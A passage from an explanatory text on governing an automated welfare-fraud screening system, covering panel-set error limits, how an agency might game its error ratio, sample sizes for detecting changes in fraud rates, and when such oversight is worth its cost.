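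The agency could stay within the range and still do more harm. If it counted honest mistakes on forms as fraud, its official ratio would stay at eight while more innocent people lost money. It could also take longer over reviews, which would make each wrongful suspension worse without increasing the number of them. For these reasons, a new label must go back to the panel, and the law in the example limits both the number and the length of suspensions.

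A change in the base rate of fraud may be hard to detect. A random check of 500 claims would find about ten frauds if the rate were 2 per cent and about five if it were 1 per cent, so a result of seven would be almost equally likely at either rate. Checking 2,000 claims would separate the two rates much more clearly, with about 40 frauds or 20, but it would take up investigators' time and trouble many honest people. If the agency can't check that many claims, it should publish a range for its errors instead of a precise figure.

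To avoid helping fraudsters, the agency could tell only panel members and auditors, in confidence, which answers raise a score.

No procedure would settle every disagreement. A claimant who believes the state must never stop an honest person's payment can try to persuade Parliament to adopt a stricter limit, but if she fails, the agency will still impose a risk on her that she rejects.

The arrangement is also expensive, and many systems do not warrant it. A library that uses software to decide which readers with overdue books to remind first does not need a citizens' panel, because a mistaken reminder wastes only a minute of a reader's time. The expense is easier to justify when an error can take away someone's income, home or liberty and the person cannot choose another provider.
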